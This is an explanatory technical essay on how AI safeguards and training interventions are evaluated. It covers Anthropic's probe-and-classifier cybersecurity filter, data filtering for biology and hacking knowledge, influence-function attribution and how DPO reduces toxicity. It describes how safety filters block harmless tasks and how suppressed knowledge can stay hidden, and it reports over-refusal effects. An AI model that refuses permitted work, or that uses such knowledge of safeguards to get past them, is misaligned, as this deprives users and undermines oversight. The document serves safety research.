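Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are two versions of what Anthropic calls "the same underlying model" (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. According to Mowshowitz (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), the only difference between the two is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards. If Mythos reliably completes a task and Fable reliably does not, the safeguards are therefore the cause, and showing this requires no retraining.

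Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes how the cybersecurity filter works. A probe reads the model's activations in every conversation and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity. Flagged conversations go to a second language model, trained as a classifier, and the outputs of the probe and the classifier together determine whether to block. When the filter blocks, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

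With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced complete working exploits in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, a test based on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic published no matching figure for Fable 5.1. It reasoned that because the classifiers "consistently fire" on all its cybersecurity tests, Fable must perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The inference is sensible, but Anthropic could have measured Fable's performance on the same test.

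The same comparison can show both a filter's benefit and its side effects. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which measures how well models carry out realistic command-line tasks, and Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards reacting to tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

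Figures for an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, allow a rough check on how the filter lowers scores. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the filter interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, and that Opus 4.8 took over partway through. jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5* lists scores of 88% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Suppose the interrupted attempts succeeded as often as Opus 4.8 does on average, and the rest as often as Mythos 5 does. Fable 5 would then score

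0.791 × 88 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%.

On this assumption the filter would lower the score by 1.1 points, but it lowered it by 3.7. If the whole drop came from the interrupted attempts, their success rate must have fallen by about 18 points, although Opus 4.8 is only about 5 points worse than Mythos 5 overall. Some of this difference may be chance. The interrupted tasks may also be unusually hard for Opus 4.8, or a model that continues another's work may do worse than one that starts from the beginning. Anthropic could distinguish between the last two explanations by having Opus 4.8 attempt the interrupted tasks from the beginning.

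### Why the classifier blocks what it blocks

Comparing Fable with Mythos treats the filter as a single part that is either on or off, so it doesn't explain why the filter blocks one request and lets another through. The probe and the classifier were both trained, so nobody wrote down the rules they follow. A developer who says the filter blocked a conversation because the conversation was dangerous is making a mechanism claim about a second neural network, and needs separate evidence for it.

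Anthropic partly explains the false alarms by saying that it chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, accepting that the filter would block some harmless requests. This doesn't explain why some harmless tasks are blocked and others aren't. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges, added attacks generated by automated testers, and gave more weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Terminal-Bench also consists of agent tasks, so perhaps the classifiers learned to react partly to the general look of a long technical session. A developer could test this guess by taking harmless tasks that the filter allows, adding one feature at a time, such as security vocabulary or extra steps, and recording when the blocking starts. Replaying the same conversations with only the probe or only the classifier would show which of them produces the false alarms.

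### Models that never read the documents

An output filter runs on the developer's servers, so it offers no protection once the developer publishes the model's weights. The developer also can't withdraw downloaded copies in the way that OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore tested whether a model remains ignorant of a dangerous subject if its training data excludes that subject. As the test subject, they chose facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves, and they measured the model's knowledge of them with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test.

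They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter was identical in the main stage. In the final stage, a small classifier checked the flagged documents, and the filter removed only the 4.96% of documents that failed this check, replacing them with flagged documents that had passed. The check used less than 1% as much computation as training.

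O'Brien and colleagues then trained models on the unfiltered data and on both filtered versions. Each model had the same design, with 6.9 billion weights, and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered datasets were smaller, so the researchers used a little of their text twice to reach the same total.

The researchers trained the unfiltered model until it scored 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing among the four choices would give 25%. But they found that always picking the longest answer gives 46%, so 50% need not reflect much knowledge of biology. They therefore made two stricter versions of the test. One drops every question that three other models all answered correctly from the choices alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, without ever showing it the choices together.

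The filtered models did no better than chance on the version without visible choices. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but higher than models treated with *circuit breaking*, a form of retraining that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text. Tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside the filtered area of biology showed no apparent overall loss, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

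This experiment gives much stronger evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison of two commercial releases could. The models had the same design and amount of training, so the filtered data is the obvious explanation for the difference. A general shortage of text would probably have lowered the other scores too, and a lucky training run is unlikely because two filters of different strictness both worked. But the experiment shows only the effect of removing the documents as a group, and doesn't identify which ones had supplied the knowledge. The strong filter discarded anything with two listed terms, including much harmless writing.

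### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on up to 305 million tokens of text about the unwanted subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing retraining methods. They acknowledge that this is not a large amount of training in absolute terms. Their result therefore supports the claim that filtering withstands further training up to roughly that limit, for this kind of knowledge and models of this size.

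They also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which gives better evidence about mechanism. The filtered models' scores on the unwanted subject did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The Wikipedia text is unlikely to have taught the missing facts, so the models treated with circuit breaking had probably kept those facts all along in a form that their usual answers did not reveal. Circuit breaking and data filtering had looked about equally good on the original tests, so a developer who saw only those scores could not have told whether a model's knowledge was hidden or absent.

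The filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer, so they could understand the subject even though they hadn't memorized the facts. O'Brien and colleagues expected deliberately false documents about the subject to suppress the models' knowledge further, but fine-tuning on such documents often raised their scores. False statements can't teach correct facts, and the researchers speculate that the biology-themed text instead made the models better at exploiting hints in the questions.

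If so, the reverse could also be true: removing biology text might lower a score partly by making a model less familiar with this kind of question. This probably doesn't explain most of the drop, because training on hundreds of millions of tokens of scientific text on the subject should have restored any lost familiarity, yet the filtered models remained resistant. Still, the difference in scores may not be entirely a difference in knowledge.

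O'Brien and colleagues leave open how a model's ignorance appears in its internal activity, and they released their models partly so that others could study this. Activation patching, which here would mean copying activity from one model into the other, would be harder than for a fix made by fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model usually keeps much of the original's internal organization. Two models trained from scratch on different data may represent the same thing along different directions, so activity copied from one may mean little in the other. Training a separate probe on each model would avoid this problem. If a probe could pick out the correct answers from the unfiltered model's activations but not from the filtered model's, that would be evidence that the filtered model lacks the facts rather than just failing to use them.

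This filter's success doesn't show that data filters work for every unwanted behavior. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior than models trained with it. They hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of its documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which require no particular fact. If they are right, their results give little support for filtering out creature words, because mentioning goblins is a habit that requires no special knowledge.

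### What it means to say that Moonshot's filter worked

In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI applied a data filter to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company had reduced the model's "cyber-offensive capabilities" and planned to publish its weights. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

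Moonshot can say that the filter worked if that means the model is worse at hacking than it would have been without it. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the test. With 100 tasks, each attempted once, the margin of error on the 9.5-point difference would be about 10 points either way, so the filter might have had no real effect. With 1,000 tasks, the margin would be about 3 points.

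The new model's hacking score is 48 points higher than the old model's. Without the filter, it would have been 57.5 points higher, so the filter canceled about a sixth of the increase. Measured in log-odds, which give more weight to changes near the top of the scale, the filter canceled about a quarter. Somebody who reads that the company "cut" its model's hacking skills could easily think the new model is less capable of hacking than the old one.

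A regulator might instead want to know whether the filter made the model safe to publish. A percentage alone can't show that, because Moonshot would also have to say in advance what level of ability is too dangerous and then show that the filtered model falls below it. If that level is under 81%, the filter failed, even though the 9.5-point drop is real.

The causal claim is also less certain than in *Deep Ignorance*. It holds if the 90.5% and the 81% came from two training runs that differed only in the cyberattack material, but Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes Moonshot's announcement as a launch post, not a technical report. The rise from the previous model's 33% can't measure the effect of that material, because Maier reports that K3.1 Pro also received substantially more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task.

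That extra training may be why so much ability survived. Writing an exploit draws on general programming skill, which a model can learn from tasks unrelated to attacks, so removing cyberattack material would take away only what that material had added. Moonshot could test this by training a version with the usual cyberattack material but without the extra training on ordinary programming. If the hacking score fell much further than 9.5 points, general programming would be the larger source of hacking ability.

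The durability that O'Brien and colleagues found may not apply to Kimi either. They filtered their data from the start of training, but Maier concludes that K3.1 Pro has the same base model as its predecessor and differs mainly in the later stages of training. If the filter affected only those stages, anything the base model had learned about cyberattacks could remain in K3.1 Pro.

O'Brien and colleagues published both their filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone can repeat the comparison. According to Maier, Moonshot promised to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro by November 4, 2026. Outsiders could then check the 81% figure, but to check the 90.5% figure they would need the unfiltered model, and publishing that would defeat the purpose of the filter.

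## Tracing a behavior to training examples

O'Brien and colleagues showed that a large group of documents had supplied a model's knowledge of a subject, but not which documents in the group mattered. Researchers use *training-data attribution* to estimate how much each training example contributed to a behavior. A developer who trusts the estimates could delete or correct a few examples and explain the fix by pointing to them. That explanation would be more specific than OpenAI's goblin audit, which compared reward scores but did not estimate any training example's effect on the model.

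The most direct way to measure a training example's contribution is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for each of 64,000 examples would take 64,000 training runs. Attribution methods estimate the result instead. *TRAK* (2023) proposes judging these methods by how well they predict the behavior of models trained on only part of the data. By that standard, they have had some success with small models and narrow facts, but much less with chatbots' general tendencies.

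### How an influence function works

An *influence function* estimates how a network's behavior would change if one example counted slightly more in training (*upweighting* the example). Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the *loss*, a number that is high when the network gives a low probability to the answer in a training example. Let L(z) be the loss on one example *z*, J the average loss over all N examples, and *f* a number that measures the behavior, such as the log-probability of a flattering reply. The derivation has four steps.

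1. Suppose training has brought J to its lowest point. The slope of J is then zero in every direction, which is written ∇J = 0.
2. Make *z* count more by adding ε·L(z) to J, where ε is a tiny number. The lowest point moves to a place where ∇J + ε∇L(z) = 0.
3. If the weights move by a small amount Δθ, the slope of J changes by HΔθ. Here H, the *Hessian*, is a table of how sharply J curves in each direction. At the new lowest point HΔθ + ε∇L(z) = 0, so Δθ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
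4. This movement changes the behavior by ∇f·Δθ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of the example:

I(z) = −∇f·H⁻¹∇L(z)

The *gradient* ∇L(z) contains one number for each weight, the rate at which the loss on *z* changes as that weight increases. ∇f contains the corresponding rates for the behavior. H⁻¹ converts the example's gradient into a movement of the weights. The weights move further in directions where J is nearly flat, just as a marble pushed from the bottom of a bowl rolls further if the bowl is shallow.

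With this formula, a positive score means that upweighting the example should strengthen the behavior. Some papers, such as *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), leave out the minus sign because they report the effect of removing an example. Readers have to check a paper's sign convention before concluding that an example encouraged a behavior.

For a network with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so nobody computes it in full. A common approximation called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces its part of H with two much smaller tables. One describes the signals entering the layer, and the other the gradients at its output. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to two million. EK-FAC then uses the gradients of real training examples to correct the estimated curvature along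 each main direction.

A small error in H can still cause a large error in the score. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that inverting H can multiply the error by as much as the ratio of H's steepest curvature to its flattest. In ordinary language models, this ratio is large enough to make the errors significant.

### From a tiny change to deletion

Deleting an example means setting ε to −1/N, so the formula predicts that the behavior will change by −I(z)/N. This prediction can be wrong even for a model with one weight and an exact H. Suppose the training data are the numbers 0, 0, 8 and 8, and training sets the weight θ to their average, 4. The loss on a number *y* is ½(θ − y)², H is 1, and the behavior is θ itself. The gradient for an 8 is 4 − 8 = −4, so its influence is 4. The formula predicts that deleting one 8 will lower θ by 1, but θ falls by 1.33,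 to 2.67. The predictions for the two 8s add up to a drop of 2, but deleting both lowers θ by 4.

With thousands of training examples, the error from deleting one would be negligible. But a developer who wants to remove a behavior will usually delete a group of similar examples, and adding up individual scores is least reliable for such groups. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) notes that influence functions assume the effects of examples add up, which is not true of real models. For example, if ten documents state the same fact, deleting one may have no effect even though deleting all ten removes the fact. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) found that individual examples mattered less to image-generating models as the training set grew, until some outputs no longer depended on any single example.

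The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and developers rarely train a language model for that long. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing data, changing how much it counts and replacing it are different interventions, so an estimate of one's effect doesn't justify a claim about another.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

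In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these interventions on the same training examples. They studied *abstention*, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. They fine-tuned each of four open models, which had between one and seven billion weights, on 64,000 examples.

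They defined *f* as the average log-probability that the model gave to abstaining answers on 300 separate questions. They scored all the training examples with EK-FAC and selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and the 1,600 lowest-scoring, each 2.5% of the data. Upweighting the highest-scoring examples or deleting the lowest-scoring ones should make the model abstain more often.

They then retrained each model from the same starting point, with the same settings and the same order of examples. In different runs, they deleted the selected examples, counted them twice, or replaced their answers with either abstentions or statements that the model would comply. As controls, they did the same to equally large sets of random examples. The controls matter because 1,600 new abstentions could teach a model to abstain regardless of which examples they were added to.

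Deleting or upweighting the examples had weak, unstable effects that were not reliably larger than those of the random controls. Deleting examples that supposedly encouraged abstention sometimes made abstention more common. Luo and colleagues also tried half as many examples, twice as many, and several degrees of upweighting, but found no consistent relationship between the size of the change and its effect.

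Rewriting the answers worked much better. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions each model abstained on, before and after Luo and colleagues replaced 1,600 answers with abstentions.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
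| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the answers in the opposite direction made abstention less common, and rewriting more examples generally had larger effects in both directions. The rewrites that increased abstention also made the models decline more questions that they should have answered. In OLMo2-7B, rewriting the lowest-scoring examples reduced the share of abstentions that were appropriate from 77% to 68%.

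Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. On one set of harmful requests, the model's safety score was 79.2% with the original data and 78.4% after deleting the examples at either end of the ranking. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals raised it to 88.0%, while rewriting them as compliance lowered it to 33.4%. But rewriting random examples as compliance lowered it to 34.6%, so choosing examples by influence score made almost no difference to the compliance rewrites on this test. The refusal rewrites also lowered the model's score on a test of whether it still answers harmless requests from 51.6% to 25.2%.

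### Why leverage is not contribution

Luo and colleagues found that rewriting the answers in the selected examples greatly increased the abstention rate, while deleting the examples had a small and inconsistent effect. The effect of deletion measures what the examples contributed, given everything else in the training data. The large increase from rewriting doesn't show that the original examples controlled abstention, because it depends on new answers that were not in the original data.

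The selected examples had *leverage*, meaning that changing their answers was an effective way to change the model's behavior. This doesn't show that the original answers caused the behavior, because the model might have learned it without them. Many contained questions close to the target behavior, including a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. New answers to such questions can change how a model treats similar ones, whatever the old answers taught it.

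The effect of rewriting a training example also seems to depend on how much the new answer differs from the old one. Luo and colleagues used a linear probe to select the examples that most strongly activated an "unanswerable" direction in the model. Rewriting the answers to these examples as abstentions had much less effect than doing so for examples chosen by influence, probably because many of the probe-selected answers already abstained. In three of the four models, the best results came from rewriting the examples with the lowest influence scores, which supposedly discouraged abstention.

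A developer who rewrites 1,600 flattering answers as candid ones and then sees less flattery can truthfully say that the rewriting caused the drop, if the controls support that claim. To say that the model had learned to flatter from the original answers, the developer would also have to delete them and retrain. If deleting them barely reduced the flattery, that wouldn't prove the model had learned nothing from them, because it could have learned the same thing from other examples or earlier training.

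### Where deletion works

Deleting training examples also had little effect in experiments on other chatbot habits. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviors, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, with methods based on the model's activations, and with a language model that read every example. They then retrained without the top 10% or 25%. For almost every behavior except refusal, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing random ones. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feelings", yet removing the 10% ranked highest for telling users that their feelings are valid did not reduce that behavior.

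Most of the behaviors also appeared when Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on coding problems. They suspect that earlier training had already taught the model to act like various assistants, and that almost any fine-tuning makes these habits appear together. If so, even a perfect attribution method would find no small group of fine-tuning examples responsible for them. Refusal, however, did not increase with coding problems alone, but it returned when they added the documents that their methods had linked to it. This is good evidence that the model learned to refuse from those documents.

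Rosser and Lee checked their methods on a case with a known source. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones, and 18.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing 6,000 random examples reduced this to 13.9%, and removing the 6,000 chosen by EK-FAC reduced it to 12.2%. The language model that read the documents picked out 97% of the financial examples, and removing the examples it picked reduced the rate to zero. So deletion can work when all the harmful data comes from one recognizable source, but this is also the easiest case to diagnose, because a person could find the source by reading the data.

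*DATE-LM* (2025) reports a similar success with planted false facts, such as documents in which Canada replaced Italy. Retraining without the ten highest-scoring examples for each name reduced the false answers more than retraining without examples chosen by simpler methods. As with the biology facts in *Deep Ignorance*, the false answers depended on specific information that few documents contained.

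Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested 15 grammatical patterns in five small models trained from scratch on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each pattern, they used EK-FAC to find the 60,000 most influential sentences among those that handwritten rules identified as not containing the pattern. They removed these sentences and retrained each model with the same initial weights and data order. For every pattern in every model, accuracy fell further than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points.

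The effect was also specific. Removing the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, and on any other pattern by a median of 0.3. These sentences made up about 2.5% of the data, the same share that Luo and colleagues deleted with little effect, so the amount removed cannot explain why the results differed. A likelier explanation is that Dai and colleagues controlled all of their models' training data, while the models that Luo and colleagues used had already undergone extensive training, which could have taught them when to abstain.

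Sometimes targeting parts of documents works better than deleting whole ones. Matlin and colleagues describe research on a small model that produced toxic text. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by a third, but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers then penalized small clusters of high-scoring words during training, about 2% of the total, and reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten. However, a penalty adds a new training signal, as a rewritten answer does, so its success shows that these words were good places to intervene, but not how much toxicity they had originally caused.

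### The price of checking

Dai and colleagues trained 270 models to check their scores, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialized processor). Each model had 67 million weights, about a hundredth as many as the largest model Luo and colleagues tested. Rosser and Lee computed EK-FAC scores for a model with seven billion weights in about 16 GPU-hours (two hours on eight processors). A developer can therefore list the supposedly responsible examples with fairly little computation, but checking the list may take far more.

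Developers also can't tell from these results how large an effect to expect elsewhere. Dai and colleagues caution that their experiment does not show that influence scores predict the size of the drop after retraining. The largest drops were generally on patterns the models had barely learned in the first place.

Small models offer a partial check that takes less compute. Luo and colleagues used scores from their smallest model to choose which examples to rewrite for the other three, and these choices generally worked better than random ones. But the models' rankings differed considerably. The two OLMo2 models shared 41.5% of their highest-scoring examples, while 12% to 15% of Gemma's lowest-scoring examples were among another model's highest-scoring ones. By chance, this overlap would be about 2.5%. The same example can therefore be scored as encouraging abstention in one model and discouraging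 it in another.

### Disagreement between methods

Different attribution methods often trace the same output to different training examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and five kinds of task. Some methods used gradients, some used the model's internal states, and others compared texts by meaning, using a separate network, or by shared words. Methods based on different kinds of information produced rankings with little in common. Even the rankings from influence functions and simpler gradient methods were almost uncorrelated overall, although the scores from one could often predict which of two examples the other would rank higher.

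Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make. A developer could do the same in good faith by trying several methods and keeping the one whose examples look most convincing. Naming the method before seeing its results would help prevent this.

Technical settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When a single document stated a fact, EK-FAC ranked it first about 70% of the time. When 50 documents stated it, only about 45% of them appeared in the top 50. On the same two measures, the method introduced in *TRAK* fell from about 90% to below 10%, and adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced its score almost to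 zero. A keyword search did well throughout, because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. If a model gives probability *p* to the correct next word, the gradient of the standard loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds. For a word that the model predicts with 99% probability, this factor is 0.01, so the words it has learned best have almost no effect on the score. In one test of a simpler gradient method, switching to log-odds and using only the ten highest-scoring words in each document raised the share of correct documents found from 1% to 100%. Two developers whose methods differed only in these settings could trace the same behavior to entirely different documents.

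Reading the highest-scoring examples is not a reliable way to check influence scores. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then tested whether influence functions could find those sentences. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern. The scores may still be right, because Dai and colleagues found that sentences without a pattern can help a model learn it. Resemblance also doesn't prove that an example contributed. OpenAI researchers have matched web documents to features of a misaligned persona inside a model, but a document can match without having taught the model anything.

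### Following the training run step by step

*Trajectory-based attribution* avoids the assumption that training has reached a lowest point. It works through the record of a training run and estimates how leaving an example out of one update would have affected the final model. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, start from this formula:

change in test loss ≈ η∇ℓ·(1 − ηH)…(1 − ηH)·∇L(z)

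Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on a test question at the end of training. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example z when the model trained on it. Each later update contributes a factor (1 − ηH), with its own values of η and H, that shrinks or stretches the original change. For example, if the model has a single weight, the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature is 2, each later update multiplies the change by 0.8. After ten updates, about 11% of it remains.

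Deng and colleagues identify three sources of error. First, the formula describes a simple training procedure, while developers almost always use the more complicated AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight and carries information over from earlier updates. Second, the formula treats the effect of each small change as proportional to its size, and the resulting errors accumulate over the run. Third, processors do not perform exactly the same arithmetic every time, although this contributed relatively little.

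To measure the total error, they repeated training runs with one example left out of one update and compared the real effects with the predicted ones. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Each row covers the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

| Model | Simple formula | Formula adapted to AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
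| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

Accounting for AdamW improved the predictions considerably, and they were most accurate at the lowest learning rates. But a developer who lowers the learning rate to make attribution more accurate trains a different model from the one that needs explaining. The tests also measured the effect of leaving out a single example once, so a good score on them is only weak support for a prediction about deleting 1,600 examples from an entire run.

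### Explaining one particular model

Retraining is also an imperfect standard. Developers usually start from random weights and shuffle the examples, so a model retrained without an example may differ from the original for unrelated reasons. Luo and colleagues and Dai and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping the starting weights and the order of the data the same. The alternative is to average the results of many training runs, which Ley and colleagues say takes too much computation to be practical. A more basic objection is that retraining is not the only valid standard for explaining a particular trained model. Someone who asks why a released chatbot gave a certain answer wants to know about that chatbot rather than a different, retrained model.

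Ley and colleagues designed a language model whose outputs are easier to trace to training examples. It predicts the next word mostly from a small number of *prototypes*, directions that training keeps close to the model's internal states on real text. For the unfinished phrase "it can be fixed with a little", one prototype mainly supported "bit", while others supported "help" or "love". Researchers can look up the training passages nearest to each prototype. They can also switch a prototype off and see how the output changes, without training another model.

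This kind of experiment can show that an answer depended on a particular prototype. It provides weaker evidence about the training data, since a passage can lie close to a prototype without having created it. The method also works best in a model designed with prototypes from the start. When Ley and colleagues added prototypes to an ordinary trained model, the prototypes were useful but lay much further from the model's internal states on real text.

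The objection is fair when a developer is investigating a single answer or incident. But a developer who deletes examples, retrains and releases the new model is claiming something about how changing the data changes the model, and retraining is the natural way to test that claim. Even if influence scores describe the original model accurately, deleting the highest-scoring examples might not improve the retrained one.

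## How preference training reduces toxic text

Influence scores connect a behavior with training examples, but they don't show what training changed inside the model. Researchers have looked for that change in models retrained to write fewer insults, slurs and obscenities. In 2024, one team attributed the improvement to reduced activity in "toxic" neurons. Another team, which included a member of the first, later found that these neurons alone reproduce only 2% to 24% of the improvement.

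### Training on pairs of answers

Both teams studied *direct preference optimization* (DPO). Each training example consists of a prompt and two continuations, one preferred to the other. Developers had previously used such pairs to train a separate reward model, then applied reinforcement learning to raise the reward while keeping the language model close to its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can pursue the same goal with a single loss and no separate reward model.

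Let π(y) be the probability that the model being trained gives to a continuation *y* of some prompt. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that a fixed *reference model* gives to *y*. The reference model is usually a copy of the model from before DPO. The derivation has four steps.

1. Reinforcement learning looks for the π with the highest average reward r(y), minus β times a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.
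2. The best possible π is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).
3. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + c, where c is the same for every continuation of one prompt.
4. A standard model of human choice puts the probability of preferring y₊ to y₋ at σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋)), where σ turns any number into a probability. The two c's cancel, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

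L = −log σ(β log(π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − β log(π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)))

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both inner logarithms are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred continuation and halves that of the other. With β at 0.1, the loss falls only to 0.63, and training keeps pushing the two probabilities further apart. With β at 1, the loss falls to 0.22, so moving further from the reference can reduce it by less.

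This loss depends only on the probabilities of whole continuations, so many different internal changes could lower it equally well. Only experiments on the trained model can show which ones occurred.

### The toxic-neuron account

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million weights and 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. Each neuron has a *key vector* and a *value vector*. The neuron's activity, *m*, depends on how well the residual stream matches the key vector. The neuron then adds *m* times its value vector, a fixed direction, to the stream.

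To find neurons that promote toxic text, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments that people had labeled as toxic or not. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then looked for value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. They converted each of these vectors into the words it makes more likely and got lists of obscenities and insults, such as "idiots", "stupid" and "smug".

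They also showed that these directions affect the output. They gave GPT-2 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, and an automated classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. The unmodified model averaged 0.453. Subtracting a single toxic value vector from the last layer's activations lowered the average to 0.305, and subtracting the probe direction lowered it to 0.245.

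DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. The toxic value vectors were still there, but their neurons had become less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the residual stream, so it no longer matched the toxic neurons' keys. To test this, they made the key vectors of seven toxic neurons ten times larger in the retrained model. Its toxicity rose to 0.458, about the level before DPO, while its ability to predict ordinary text stayed the same.

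The case was persuasive because anyone could read the neurons' word lists, the neurons became less active after training, and amplifying them brought the toxicity back. The amplification is good evidence that DPO did not remove the model's ability to write toxic text. It is weaker evidence that making these neurons less active caused the improvement, because a tenfold increase does much more than reverse DPO's effect on them. Amplifying the same seven neurons in the original GPT-2 would be a useful control. If that also raised toxicity by about 0.25, we would learn little about DPO from the reversal.

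The training data weaken the case further. Lee and colleagues used the same probe to pick out the toxic neurons and to generate the toxic continuations, which they made by pushing GPT-2's activations toward what the probe classified as toxic. DPO thus taught the model to avoid text that the probe's direction had helped to produce, which may have made activity along that direction more likely to drop. Training on toxic text written by people would give a more independent test.

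Lee and colleagues described DPO as changing weights across many layers, which together keep the toxic neurons' activations low. People often summarize this work as DPO dampening a few toxic neurons, which leaves out how widely the weight changes are spread. Activation patching can test whether the lower activations are enough to explain the reduction in toxic text.

### How much the toxic neurons reproduce

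Yang, Sondej and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024; revised in 2025 with Lee among its authors). They trained a new toxicity probe for each model and applied DPO with the same kind of generated pairs. They counted as toxic the 256 neurons whose value vectors aligned most closely with the probe. In each original model, they set these neurons to their average activity in the DPO-trained version and changed nothing else.

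On the same 1,199 prompts, GPT-2's toxicity was 0.545 originally, 0.465 with the toxic neurons patched, and 0.210 after DPO. (These scores are higher than Lee and colleagues' because they come from a different classifier.) The share of DPO's effect that the toxic neurons reproduce is

(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.080 / 0.335 = 24%.

| Model | Original | Toxic neurons patched | After DPO | Share reproduced |
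|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2% |
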